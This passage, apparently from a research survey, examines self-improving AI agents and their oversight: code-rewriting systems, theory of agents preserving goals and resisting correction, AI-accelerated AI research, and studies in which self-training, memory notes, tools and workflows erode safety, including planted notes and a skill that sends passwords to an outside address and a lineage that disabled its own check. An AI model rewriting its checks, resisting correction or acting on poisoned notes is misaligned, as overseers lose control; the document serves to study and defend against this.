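*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a system can improve its own method. The paper notes that the DGM uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. The DGM also relies on the coincidence that fixing code in a benchmark takes much the same skill as fixing its own code. Getting better at writing apologies to customers wouldn't make the refund agent better at programming itself.

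A hyperagent is one editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. On coding, the system did about as well as the DGM. On predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, it rose from 0% to 71% on held-out tasks, while the original DGM stayed at 0%. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and some of the early progress came from correcting that.

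The best evidence for a better method comes from a transfer test. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. The figures are the median gains in grading accuracy, in percentage points:

| What carried over from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts |
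|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 10 |
| The meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that writes the changes, so these systems had learned something general about how to improve an agent. Meta agents from the adapted DGM produced no improvement in the same test.

But the advantage was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds of rewriting their meta agents, systems with transferred parts reached 64% and systems that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. If better methods led to ever faster improvement, the gap should have grown. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The model's weights, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, and so did parent selection in the main experiments.

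Some of the most useful inventions by agents free to rewrite all of their code were forms of written reflection. One hyperagent wrote code to record each generation's scores, and another feature, a memory store, held notes on what had worked and why. In one note, the agent wrote that its latest version accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected, and it then planned stricter criteria.

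*Hyperagents* also suggests that such a system could in principle improve itself at any computable task, because its programming language can express any program. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) qualifies this kind of claim. If the model, data and feedback available to the agent stay fixed, one unchanging program could simulate the whole process of self-editing. Rewriting the scaffold can therefore make an agent faster and more reliable, but it doesn't extend what the agent could in principle compute with those resources.

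### When an agent would keep its goals

An agent that can edit all of its code might also edit its goal. Theorists studied this possibility before language-model agents existed. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, because a future version with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only if the agent foresees how a modification will change its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its current utility function.

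Suppose the refund agent expects 100 refunds, and its goal gives it one point for each customer who gets the right amount. It would get 80 right. It could instead rewrite the goal to give a point for every payment, whatever the amount. It would then stop checking currencies, and only 10 customers would get the right amount. The choice depends on how the agent counts:

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Result |
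|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the effects and uses its current goal | 80 | 10 | It keeps the goal |
| Foresees the effects and uses whichever goal it will have then | 80 | 100 | It rewrites the goal |
| Uses its current goal but ignores the effects on its behaviour | 80 | 80 | It has no preference |

The third agent might rewrite its goal by accident, since it expects the same value whether or not it does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that an agent should modify itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, so under this rule the third agent would keep its old goal. The paper also concludes that an agent of the first kind won't choose to change its utility function.

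Everitt and colleagues call self-modification "harmless" in the first case, meaning only that the agent keeps its original goal. If the shop had mistakenly rewarded the agent for closing complaints, the agent would, by the same reasoning, have a motive to keep that goal and avoid correction.

### Why a successor is hard to trust

An agent that wants to keep its goal must still judge whether a new version of itself will pursue that goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this is difficult for an agent that relies on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that the problem is named after agents that "tile", meaning that an agent builds a successor much like itself, which then builds another.

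Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but is better at finding proofs. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know them yet. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the agent has to prove in T, for every statement φ about safety:

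□φ → φ

This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules it out:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So if T proves that its own proofs about safety are always right, it also proves every statement about safety, including "it is safe to pay every refund twice". This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, would make the agent's rule useless, because the agent could no longer use T to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

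The agent can avoid this problem by building a successor that uses a weaker formal system, which the agent's own system, T, can prove reliable. But that successor must then build a still weaker one, so the agents lose some of their reasoning power with each generation. An equally strong successor might still be safe, but the agent can't prove that by this route.

Both lines of theory assume agents quite unlike present ones. Everitt and colleagues' agents choose the option that scores best on an explicit utility function. A language-model agent has instructions in its prompt and tendencies in its weights, and nobody can write down a single function that it maximises. It also predicts the effects of a code change imperfectly. In the DGM, an outside program decides which versions are kept, so even if the agent had stable goals, they wouldn't protect the researchers' aims. A version that had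 become careless in some way the benchmark didn't measure would stay in the archive.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to the DGM either, because the system relies on tests and doesn't require a proof. Tests provide much weaker assurance, which covers the tasks in the test and perhaps others like them.

### Models that help to build their successors

None of these code-editing systems trained a new model. Zhang and colleagues left that to future work because of the cost. At AI companies, however, models already do much of the work of developing the next models. People still direct this process, so it is at most indirect self-improvement, but it involves far more powerful systems than the DGM.

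Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily more useful work. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates from the eightfold figure that researchers' effective output more than doubled. The estimate assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

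In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, partly because people are poor at estimating how AI affects their own work.

Results on fixed tasks are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

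In another test, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

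Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A judge model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that this comparison favors the models, because it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

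Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if models write code faster than people can read it. A Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change, and in a test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That is useful, but a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author may miss the same kinds of bugs.

Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its successor on its own. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considers this the likely next step. In December 2025, OpenAI had described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous.

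METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside estimate of how much AI is currently speeding up AI development. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

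Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold acceleration caused by AI as a warning threshold, and its public report in August put the acceleration below that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

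The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in response. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

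METR's report was their biggest reason. They take it to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this by November was less than 4%. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is more accurate, raising it to the same power gives only about 1.3.

The forecasters used several methods. If progress continues at its recent pace, they expect the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, which lets automation speed up later research, gives February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7 figure, and a later date when they also assume the effect was only 1.2 in May. They published quickly and warn of possible errors in the modelling. Several of the methods also depend on figures from Anthropic, so their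 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

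## The risks of the two routes compared

A researcher could test whether the yen lesson is safest as a note, a fine-tuning run or a patch by giving one agent the lesson in each form and running the same safety tests every time. The closest studies either cover all the routes but use different tests, or use one test but leave out changes to weights.

### One study of four routes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, which can happen without an attacker.

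To study changes to the model itself, researchers compared open-weight models before and after self-training. Four of the models had trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from running the code. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, these four responded safely in 64.0% to 70.5% of cases before training and in 57.0% to 63.5% afterwards. Safety fell even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

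Another model, SEAgent, operates a computer by mouse and keyboard and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues ran it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. After training, the share of cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one case, it began editing a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers, which it had refused to do before training. The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, most sharply for phishing websites (18.2% to 71.4%), and fell for captchas (44.4% to 12.5%). Each category has only about 14 cases, so the category figures are weak evidence, but the overall rise is stronger evidence.

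The main memory test used SE-Agent, an unrelated coding agent despite its name. It worked on 50 software bugs for three rounds and wrote down its strategies. With these notes in the prompt, its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a second memory test, seven models read records of past actions and customer ratings before handling a new request. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which the action with the best ratings was wrong for the new request. The models chose unsafely about 72% of the time on average, and never did so without the records. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent's safety held steady until about round 60, then suddenly collapsed. The agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Absolute Zero's safety, by contrast,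 declined gradually over 200 training steps. If this difference holds up, occasional tests will be more likely to miss the start of a problem caused by written notes than one caused by training.

Shao and colleagues tested the risks of tool-making by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks each. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. In the second, using that tool carelessly was dangerous, because the archive might contain a path to system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The test had no "before" stage, so this figure doesn't show a rise. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the 371 doctored versions.

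A program called AFlow searched over 20 rounds for a better workflow for an agent doing coding tasks. The winning design generated three answers and had a model combine them into one. The agent's attack success rate on malware requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, apparently because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and detailed malware is more harmful.

### Why the figures don't rank the routes

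Three parts of the study used the same 160 malware requests, so it is tempting to compare them:

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | 30.7 | 98% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 32.5% | 5.0% | 27.5 | 85% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45.0 | 45% |
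| Workflow | Qwen2.5 72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 30.7 | 85% |

The agent that kept notes in memory had the largest drop in refusal rate in percentage points, but it lost the smallest share of its original refusals. A model that refuses only 31% of requests at the start can't lose 45 points. Even after its drop, the agent with notes refused more often than any of the other models did at the start. The models also differ in size and safety training, and nobody can say how many rounds of note-taking equal 200 steps of self-training. The other parts of the study used different tests.

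In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for showing a general decline without tracing failures to particular updates. Their own benchmark simulates a personal assistant that handles email, calendars and finances, and can revise its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. Each agent that learned was compared with an otherwise identical agent that didn't. A judge model traced failures to the learning in 38.8% of tests for instructions, 37.1% for memory and 55.8% for tools and skills, while the agents that didn't learn never failed.

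The twins' perfect record is partly a product of the method, because a program rewrote the tasks to find cases where the agent that had learned failed and its twin stayed safe. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks the program tried, the failure rates were 32% with learning and 24% without, which is a better guide to the size of the effect. The model also mattered more than the kind of change. With memory updates, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%. The result is reasonable evidence that reusable tools are riskier than notes in this setting, but Das and colleagues didn't test changes to weights.

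### The routes side by side

Without a fair ranking, the routes have to be compared by how they work:

| | Notes | Weights | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can change | Any decision the model makes with the note in its prompt | Any behaviour, including on unrelated tasks | The tools, checks and steps around the model |
| How readable the change is | Anyone can read it, but its effect is uncertain | Nobody can read off a single lesson | Programmers can read it and predict much of its effect |
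| How fully people can undo it | Deletion removes the note, but not what the agent built on it | A saved copy restores everything, but removing one lesson is unreliable | The old version comes back, but past actions stand |
| How fast it spreads to other copies | At once, if they share a store | When someone deploys the new weights | When someone deploys it, or at once through shared tools |
| Who can tamper with it | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Anyone who can influence the training data or scores | Anyone who can edit it, and authors of borrowed code |
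| Whether it can alter the updating process | Yes, if notes guide what the agent records | Yes, if the model writes or judges its next training data | Yes, directly, if the updating code is within reach |

A note can influence behaviour only through the model, but that influence can still be large. Zhao and colleagues made every model they tested less safe using notes from harmless tasks, without changing the weights. Training can have broader effects, since emergent misalignment extends to subjects that the training examples never mention. A code change doesn't alter the model's knowledge or tendencies, but it can remove a payment limit for every customer.

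A reader can examine a change and still miss the danger in it. AFlow's winning workflow looked harmless, and the models that read the doctored GitHub projects missed nearly all of the malicious code. Still, notes and code can be checked directly, while someone inspecting weights has to use the model's behaviour or internal activity to infer what it learned.

Researchers have tried to remove single lessons from weights. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) describes methods that locate the weights responsible for a piece of knowledge and adjust or deactivate them, but the results can be modest. In one test in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a model still scored 43.5% on material it should have forgotten, compared with 47.9% after a method that had barely changed the model. A lesson stored in notes or code is easy to remove, but rolling back the notes or code does not recover a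 refund that the agent has already paid.

How fast a change spreads depends mostly on how the shop runs its agents. Notes in a shared store reach every copy of an agent without a software release, but the shop could hold them until someone has checked them. It could also send new weights to all its agents within minutes of training.

An attacker needs the least access to tamper with the agent's notes, because a customer's message may be enough. To influence the weights, an attacker has to get examples into the training data or distort the scores used in training. This is also easy if the shop trains on customer conversations. Code is better protected, as long as the agent doesn't use tools written by strangers.

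Notes can also alter how an agent learns, as the last row of the table shows. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes to what a memory contains from changes to the policy for managing it. The note "ignore complaints about amounts under ¥500" would change the policy, because it affects which lessons the agent writes from then on. Self-training has a similar effect when the updated model produces the next round's data. Changes to code can go further and disable the check itself, as happened in one lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

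A useful test for all three routes, from Jiang's (2026) *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, is whether the agent supplies its own goals, feedback or method of updating. A refund agent that only writes notes, but decides for itself which refunds count as successful, controls more of its own learning than one that engineers retrain every week on cases they have checked.

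### Are notes really bounded?

The best argument for treating the risk from readable notes as bounded is that deleting them all restores the original agent, as long as its weights and code have stayed fixed. Correcting a single note can also be enough to fix a problem. When Cerruti and colleagues corrected a false permission in an agent's memory, the unauthorised action almost disappeared.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The researchers ran agents through sequences of 21 tasks and erased everything between tasks except a library of skills, most of them text files. Half of the first 18 tasks were malicious and half were harmless. The last three were harmless and took place in a new session. The researchers had checked that an agent without the library handled the harmless tasks safely, so any later harm had to come through the library.

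All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and every agent ran on the same model, so ordinary use should produce less harm. But the study shows that a written skill can have effects that continue after it is deleted. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically when developers save or share code. The hook sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an address described as the team's. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. Later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that sends the settings files to the same outside address. If an engineer then deletes the skill, the hook will keep running.

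The bound also doesn't measure how much power a text has over an agent. Chen and colleagues follow one sentence, an instruction to "choose the fastest option even if it costs more", through different parts of an agent. On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. As a stored preference, it affects the agent's recommendations, and as a template for a tool's inputs, it can cause the agent to spend money. The sentence is equally easy to read and delete at each stage.

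Deleting a note becomes less effective once the agent has used it to write others. Suppose the agent reads a false note about refunds in 200 sessions and, in ten of them, writes a new lesson based on it. The store now has ten more false notes, perhaps with no record of where they came from. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) points out that a summary may combine several sources, so deleting it would destroy good information along with the bad. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing notes derived from bad ones, or on whether a bad influence returns when the agent resumes learning.

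### From notes to weights and back

Notes can also become training data. *SE-GA* (2026) presents an agent that operates apps with the help of a memory, then updates its weights by training on its recorded runs. Over three rounds, its success rate on the AndroidWorld benchmark rose from 28.6% to 34.5% and then 39.0%. This is a practical way to make lessons permanent, including mistaken ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) warns that better results on the current task are an unreliable reason to store a lesson, because many apparently useful lessons contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. A reviewer can delete such a lesson from the memory, but not from weights already trained on it.

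*Can Agents Truly Forget?* found that a memory store can restore access to knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from the weights, though the effect was slight for Llama 3.1 8B. *Agentic Unlearning* describes the reverse problem, in which a model regenerates a deleted note from its weights. If an agent learns by both routes, its lessons therefore need to be removed from both the memory store and the weights.

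ParamMem is a less obvious hybrid because its output looks like ordinary written reflection. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ParamMem*, wanted to make an agent's reflections more varied, because agents that retry a task often repeat the same advice to themselves. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model writes reflections on about 500 sample tasks. For programming and maths, these list mistakes that someone might make.
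2. A training program fine-tunes a separate model on the pairs of tasks and reflections, using a small set of extra weights.
3. When the agent meets a new task, the separate model writes a reflection on it, and the agent reads this along with its own notes from earlier attempts.

In symbols, with x for the task and k for the attempt:

gₖ ∼ p_φ(x)

yₖ ∼ p_θ(x, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, gₖ)

Here gₖ is the reflection from the separate model, whose weights are φ. The r's are the agent's own earlier reflections, and yₖ is its next answer. Training changes φ but not the agent's weights, θ.

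Yao and colleagues report gains in programming, maths and questions that require several facts, and the method still helped when the model wrote the training reflections itself. But storing reflections in weights doesn't guarantee an improvement. An earlier system, Retroformer, also trained a separate model to write reflections, but aimed for accuracy instead of variety. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 67.7% of the problems on a programming test, compared with 76.2% for ordinary Reflexion, which keeps its reflections as text.

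ParamMem falls outside the bound, even though a manager could read every reflection the agent receives. If the separate model has learned that yen amounts need dividing by 100, the shop can delete that advice from one prompt, but the model may write it again for the next refund. The model may also omit the advice, because Yao and colleagues deliberately add randomness after the first attempt. The shop can switch off the whole module and recover the original agent, but it can't remove just one lesson.

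### Whether notes show why an agent acted

Readable notes help with oversight only if people can learn something from them about what the agent will do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the notes in four note-taking systems. They distinguished raw logs of earlier tasks from condensed lessons. In some runs they removed the text or replaced it with unrelated material. In others they shuffled the steps of a log or replaced a lesson with meaningless symbols.

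Agents usually did much worse when the researchers removed or replaced the raw logs, but changing the lessons often made little difference. ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Removing them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of web tasks, but irrelevant lessons and even strings of symbols worked about as well as the real ones. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore come from having any text in that position. Larger models completed more tasks but did not rely on condensed lessons any more consistently.

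Lessons sometimes changed the outcome for the worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some agents pursued the task described in the lesson instead of the user's request. Others relied on an outdated description of a page, or assumed that a step had worked and stopped early. For Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, pursuing the lesson's task accounted for 79% of these failures.

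The study mostly compares success rates, and an agent can succeed equally often while taking different actions, so the results don't show that notes are generally irrelevant. Cerruti and colleagues' false permissions nearly always determined what the agent did. The most likely explanation is that specific facts and permissions have a strong effect and vague advice has a weak one. "For JPY, do not divide by 100" leaves little room for interpretation, while "handle payments carefully" is compatible with almost any refund.

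If a manager finds a suspicious note after a bad refund, the shop needs to rerun the refund several times with and without the note to tell whether it was the cause. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison couldn't isolate the effect of a single update, because each agent differed from its twin in everything it had learned. They would have needed a twin that lacked only that update. Making such a twin takes a few minutes if the update is a note or a patch. If the update changed the weights, the shop would have to retrain the model without the suspect examples, which could change other behaviour too.

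### Differences of kind and of degree

The clearest difference in kind between weights and the other two routes is that people can list, date, test and delete notes and code patches one at a time. A lesson in the weights is not a separate item, and for now even researchers who know exactly what they want a model to forget often fail to remove it cleanly. Better tools for interpreting models may reduce this difference.

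Unlike code, notes pass through a model's judgement, so the model can reject a bad note and people can notice the problem in its reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads this reasoning. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools and skills, where the fault could lie inside a tool that the model called without comment. However, a model can also ignore a good note, so a rule that must always hold, such as a refund limit, belongs in code.

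The remaining differences are of degree, and many depend on the shop's choices. The shop decides how many copies of the agent share an update, whose text can reach the note store or the training data, and whether the agent can influence its own scoring. Notes make only bounded changes inside the agent, but that does not limit the damage the agent can do. A refund agent with fixed weights, a shared note store and unlimited authority to pay could lose more money in an afternoon than a retrained agent that only drafts refunds for a clerk to approve.

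## How to oversee written lessons

People can read a note before an agent relies on it, but somebody has to decide what to check and when. An update gate for notes could have seven steps:

1. Keep the raw log of the run.
2. Link the note to the evidence for it.
3. State where the note applies and when it expires.
4. Separate facts from instructions and permissions.
5. Replay the task with and without the note.
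6. Approve the note, narrow it or reject it.
7. Save the old version of the store for a rollback.

After passing this gate, the yen note might look like this:

```
Fact:         payment records give JPY in whole yen (5000 means ¥5,000)
Instruction:  do not divide JPY amounts by 100
Permission:   none
Evidence:     complaint on order 4417, confirmed by finance; run log, 3 March
Applies to:   JPY refunds, current refund tool
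Expires:      3 September, or when the refund tool changes
Replay:       yen refunds 20 of 20 correct with note, 2 of 20 without
              dollar refunds 20 of 20 correct either way
Approved by:  finance, 4 March
```

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The full sequence is a proposal, but researchers have tested some of its steps separately. The evidence for keeping logs is indirect. Liang and colleagues' agents usually did less harm with the original conversation than with a note about it. Dreaming could correct Claude's false note about the mountain only because the transcript still existed.

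*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple automatic check on the link between a note and its evidence. Each note must cite a passage, and that passage must contain all the words of the stored value in the same order. The check accepted all 60 correct notes and rejected all 179 altered ones, in which the researchers had inserted a negation, reordered words or substituted something the source didn't contain. A language model doing the same job accepted 72 of the altered notes.

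The rule catches these kinds of alteration by design, so the perfect score is to be expected. But if the source reads "do not divide yen by 100", the note "divide yen by 100" would pass, because all its words appear in the source in order. The check also doesn't test whether the source is true, so a note that accurately quoted a fraudster's complaint would pass. It suits facts better than lessons, because lessons usually put a conclusion into new words.

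Requiring a lesson to have support from several sources helps a little. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker supplied three of the 30 runs an agent learned from. A check for diverse sources blocked all 25 candidate skills whose support came from a single group of contributors. But the experiment included no false information about who belonged to which group, and an attacker with several accounts might get past the check.

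Some evidence supports retiring old notes, but not any particular expiry date. In the study where an agent did worse with outdated notes than with no memory, replacing the old entry with the newest one scored just as badly, at 0.21, according to a chart reproduced in Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026).

Separating permissions from other statements has better support. Chen and colleagues' AuthMem-Bench tests whether an agent's memory preserves the authority of each source. Describing the source in ordinary prose reduced prohibited actions but didn't eliminate them. With structured labels for authority, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. With a sample this size, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be as high as about 1%.

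Replaying tasks before accepting a note is still mainly a proposal. Chen and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of tests before and after each change, and narrowing or holding back any change that makes the agent skip a confirmation or use a tool more freely. They would also check a note's source, scope and authority before comparing how useful it is with other notes. Otherwise, a note that saves a lot of time could be accepted even though nobody had permitted what it recommends.

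### Controls in Anthropic's products

Developers who use dreaming can review its updates or have them applied automatically, depending on where they set the job to write its result. By default, it writes to a new store, which a developer can inspect and then use or discard. Anthropic's technical reference *Create a Dream* also describes a setting that writes the result straight into the existing store.

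This choice covers only dreaming. When an agent writes a note during a session, the note goes directly into any store the agent can write to, and other sessions that share the store can read it. A shop that wants to approve these notes before other sessions read them has to build the review itself. It could give every refund agent a read-only store of approved notes and a new writable store for each session's drafts. A reviewer would then copy the good drafts into the approved store.

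Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the file system enforces the read-only setting, so the agent can't overwrite approved notes even if a customer's message persuades it to try. But memory stores are writable by default. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic warned that an attacker could use this to plant text that later sessions would read as trusted memory. It recommended read-only access for any store the agent doesn't need to change.

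Each time an agent changes a note, the service saves a version that records which session made the change, but not whether the evidence supports the note. The service has no restore function, so a developer undoes a change by retrieving the old version and writing its text back. Anthropic keeps the recent versions of existing notes but may delete others after 30 days. If the shop discovers in May that someone deleted a useful note in March, it may need its own copy to recover the note.

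### MemTX: writing a note without relying on it

Most memory stores treat whatever an agent saves as true from that moment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow a distinction from databases, where a program can write a change provisionally before committing it. Suppose an agent looks up order 841 and a tool reports that the customer is eligible for a refund. MemTX handles this in four stages:

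1. The agent drafts the statement. The program marks it as tentative and records its source, its permissions, how long it is valid and which earlier notes it came from.
2. The agent asks to commit it. The program checks whether the source or the agent's stated confidence is good enough, whether the statement is still valid, whether it conflicts with another note, and whether it depends on a note that is being withdrawn.
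3. The agent tries to pay the refund. The program blocks irreversible actions while tentative notes, including the agent's own drafts, await a decision.
4. If a committed note proves wrong, the program follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes dependent statements, holds back summaries until someone rebuilds them, and flags any refund already paid.

When two notes conflict, the program first rejects any draft based on an out-of-date view of the store, even one from a senior source. Otherwise it accepts the note from the source with more authority. If the sources have equal authority, it leaves the decision to a person.

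Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 simulated tasks, 60 with a trap and 30 without. With four of the five models, MemTX completed 81% to 96% of the tasks, while the best alternative completed 68% to 83%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX completed 76% and the best alternative 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX caused no wrong irreversible actions with any model, while the alternative that had matched it on GPT-5.5 caused them in a quarter of cases.

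These results are promising, but the researchers wrote the tasks around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent, and they built most of the competing systems themselves from published descriptions. The confidence check also seems to add little. In scripted runs, every safety measure stayed the same when the researchers set the confidence threshold so low that it had no effect. This fits the mixed record of models that judge their own work.

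MemTX has important gaps. If an agent copies private information into a shared summary without declaring the source, MemTX has no link to check. Every model failed every test of this kind, with MemTX and with all the alternatives. An agent can also retry an outdated note after MemTX rejects it. The second attempt starts from a current view of the store, so the note no longer counts as outdated and may get through.

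The third gap is in the strictest setting, which requires the store to contain at least one note approved for action before the agent can do something irreversible. The note doesn't have to be related to the action, so an approved note about delivery addresses could satisfy the requirement for a refund. The main tests with language models used a weaker setting without this requirement.

### How much can a reviewer read?

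Suppose the shop's agents write 1,000 notes a day. A program identifies 30 that touch permissions, and a reviewer reads all of them. The reviewer also reads a random 5% of the other 970, or about 49 notes. If 1% of those 970 contain the same fault, there are about ten faulty notes, and each has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten do is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So on about three days in five, the reviewer won't see a single example. A larger sample helps, but reading time grows quickly, even at one minute per note:

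| Share of the 970 read | Notes read, including the 30 | Chance of missing all ten | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 60% | 1 h 19 min |
| 10% | 127 | 35% | 2 h 7 min |
| 26% | 282 | 5% | 4 h 42 min |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 16 h 40 min |

If the fault continues at the same rate, a 5% sample has only an 8% chance of missing it five days in a row. After five days, though, the store contains about 50 faulty notes, and the agents may have used them in hundreds of refunds.

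The figures in the table hold only if the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. With a 5% sample, a tired reviewer who notices only half of the faulty notes would miss the problem on 78% of days. Many faults also can't be detected from the note alone. "The refund tool drops the last two digits" looks like a reasonable lesson to anyone who hasn't tested the tool, so a reviewer needs outside evidence, as people do in a debrief.

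The program that finds the 30 permission notes may miss others. If it files "The manager waives receipts" as a fact about the manager, the note has a 95% chance of going unread. When a note's category is unclear, the program should treat it as a permission, even though this means more notes to read.

To choose a better sample, the shop could also have a program group notes with similar wording and show the reviewer one from each group, which would help if the ten faulty notes all give the same bad advice. The program could also put the most frequently retrieved notes first, because an error in a note retrieved in 300 sessions is more urgent than one in a note that has never been used.

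### Why deleting a bad note may not be enough

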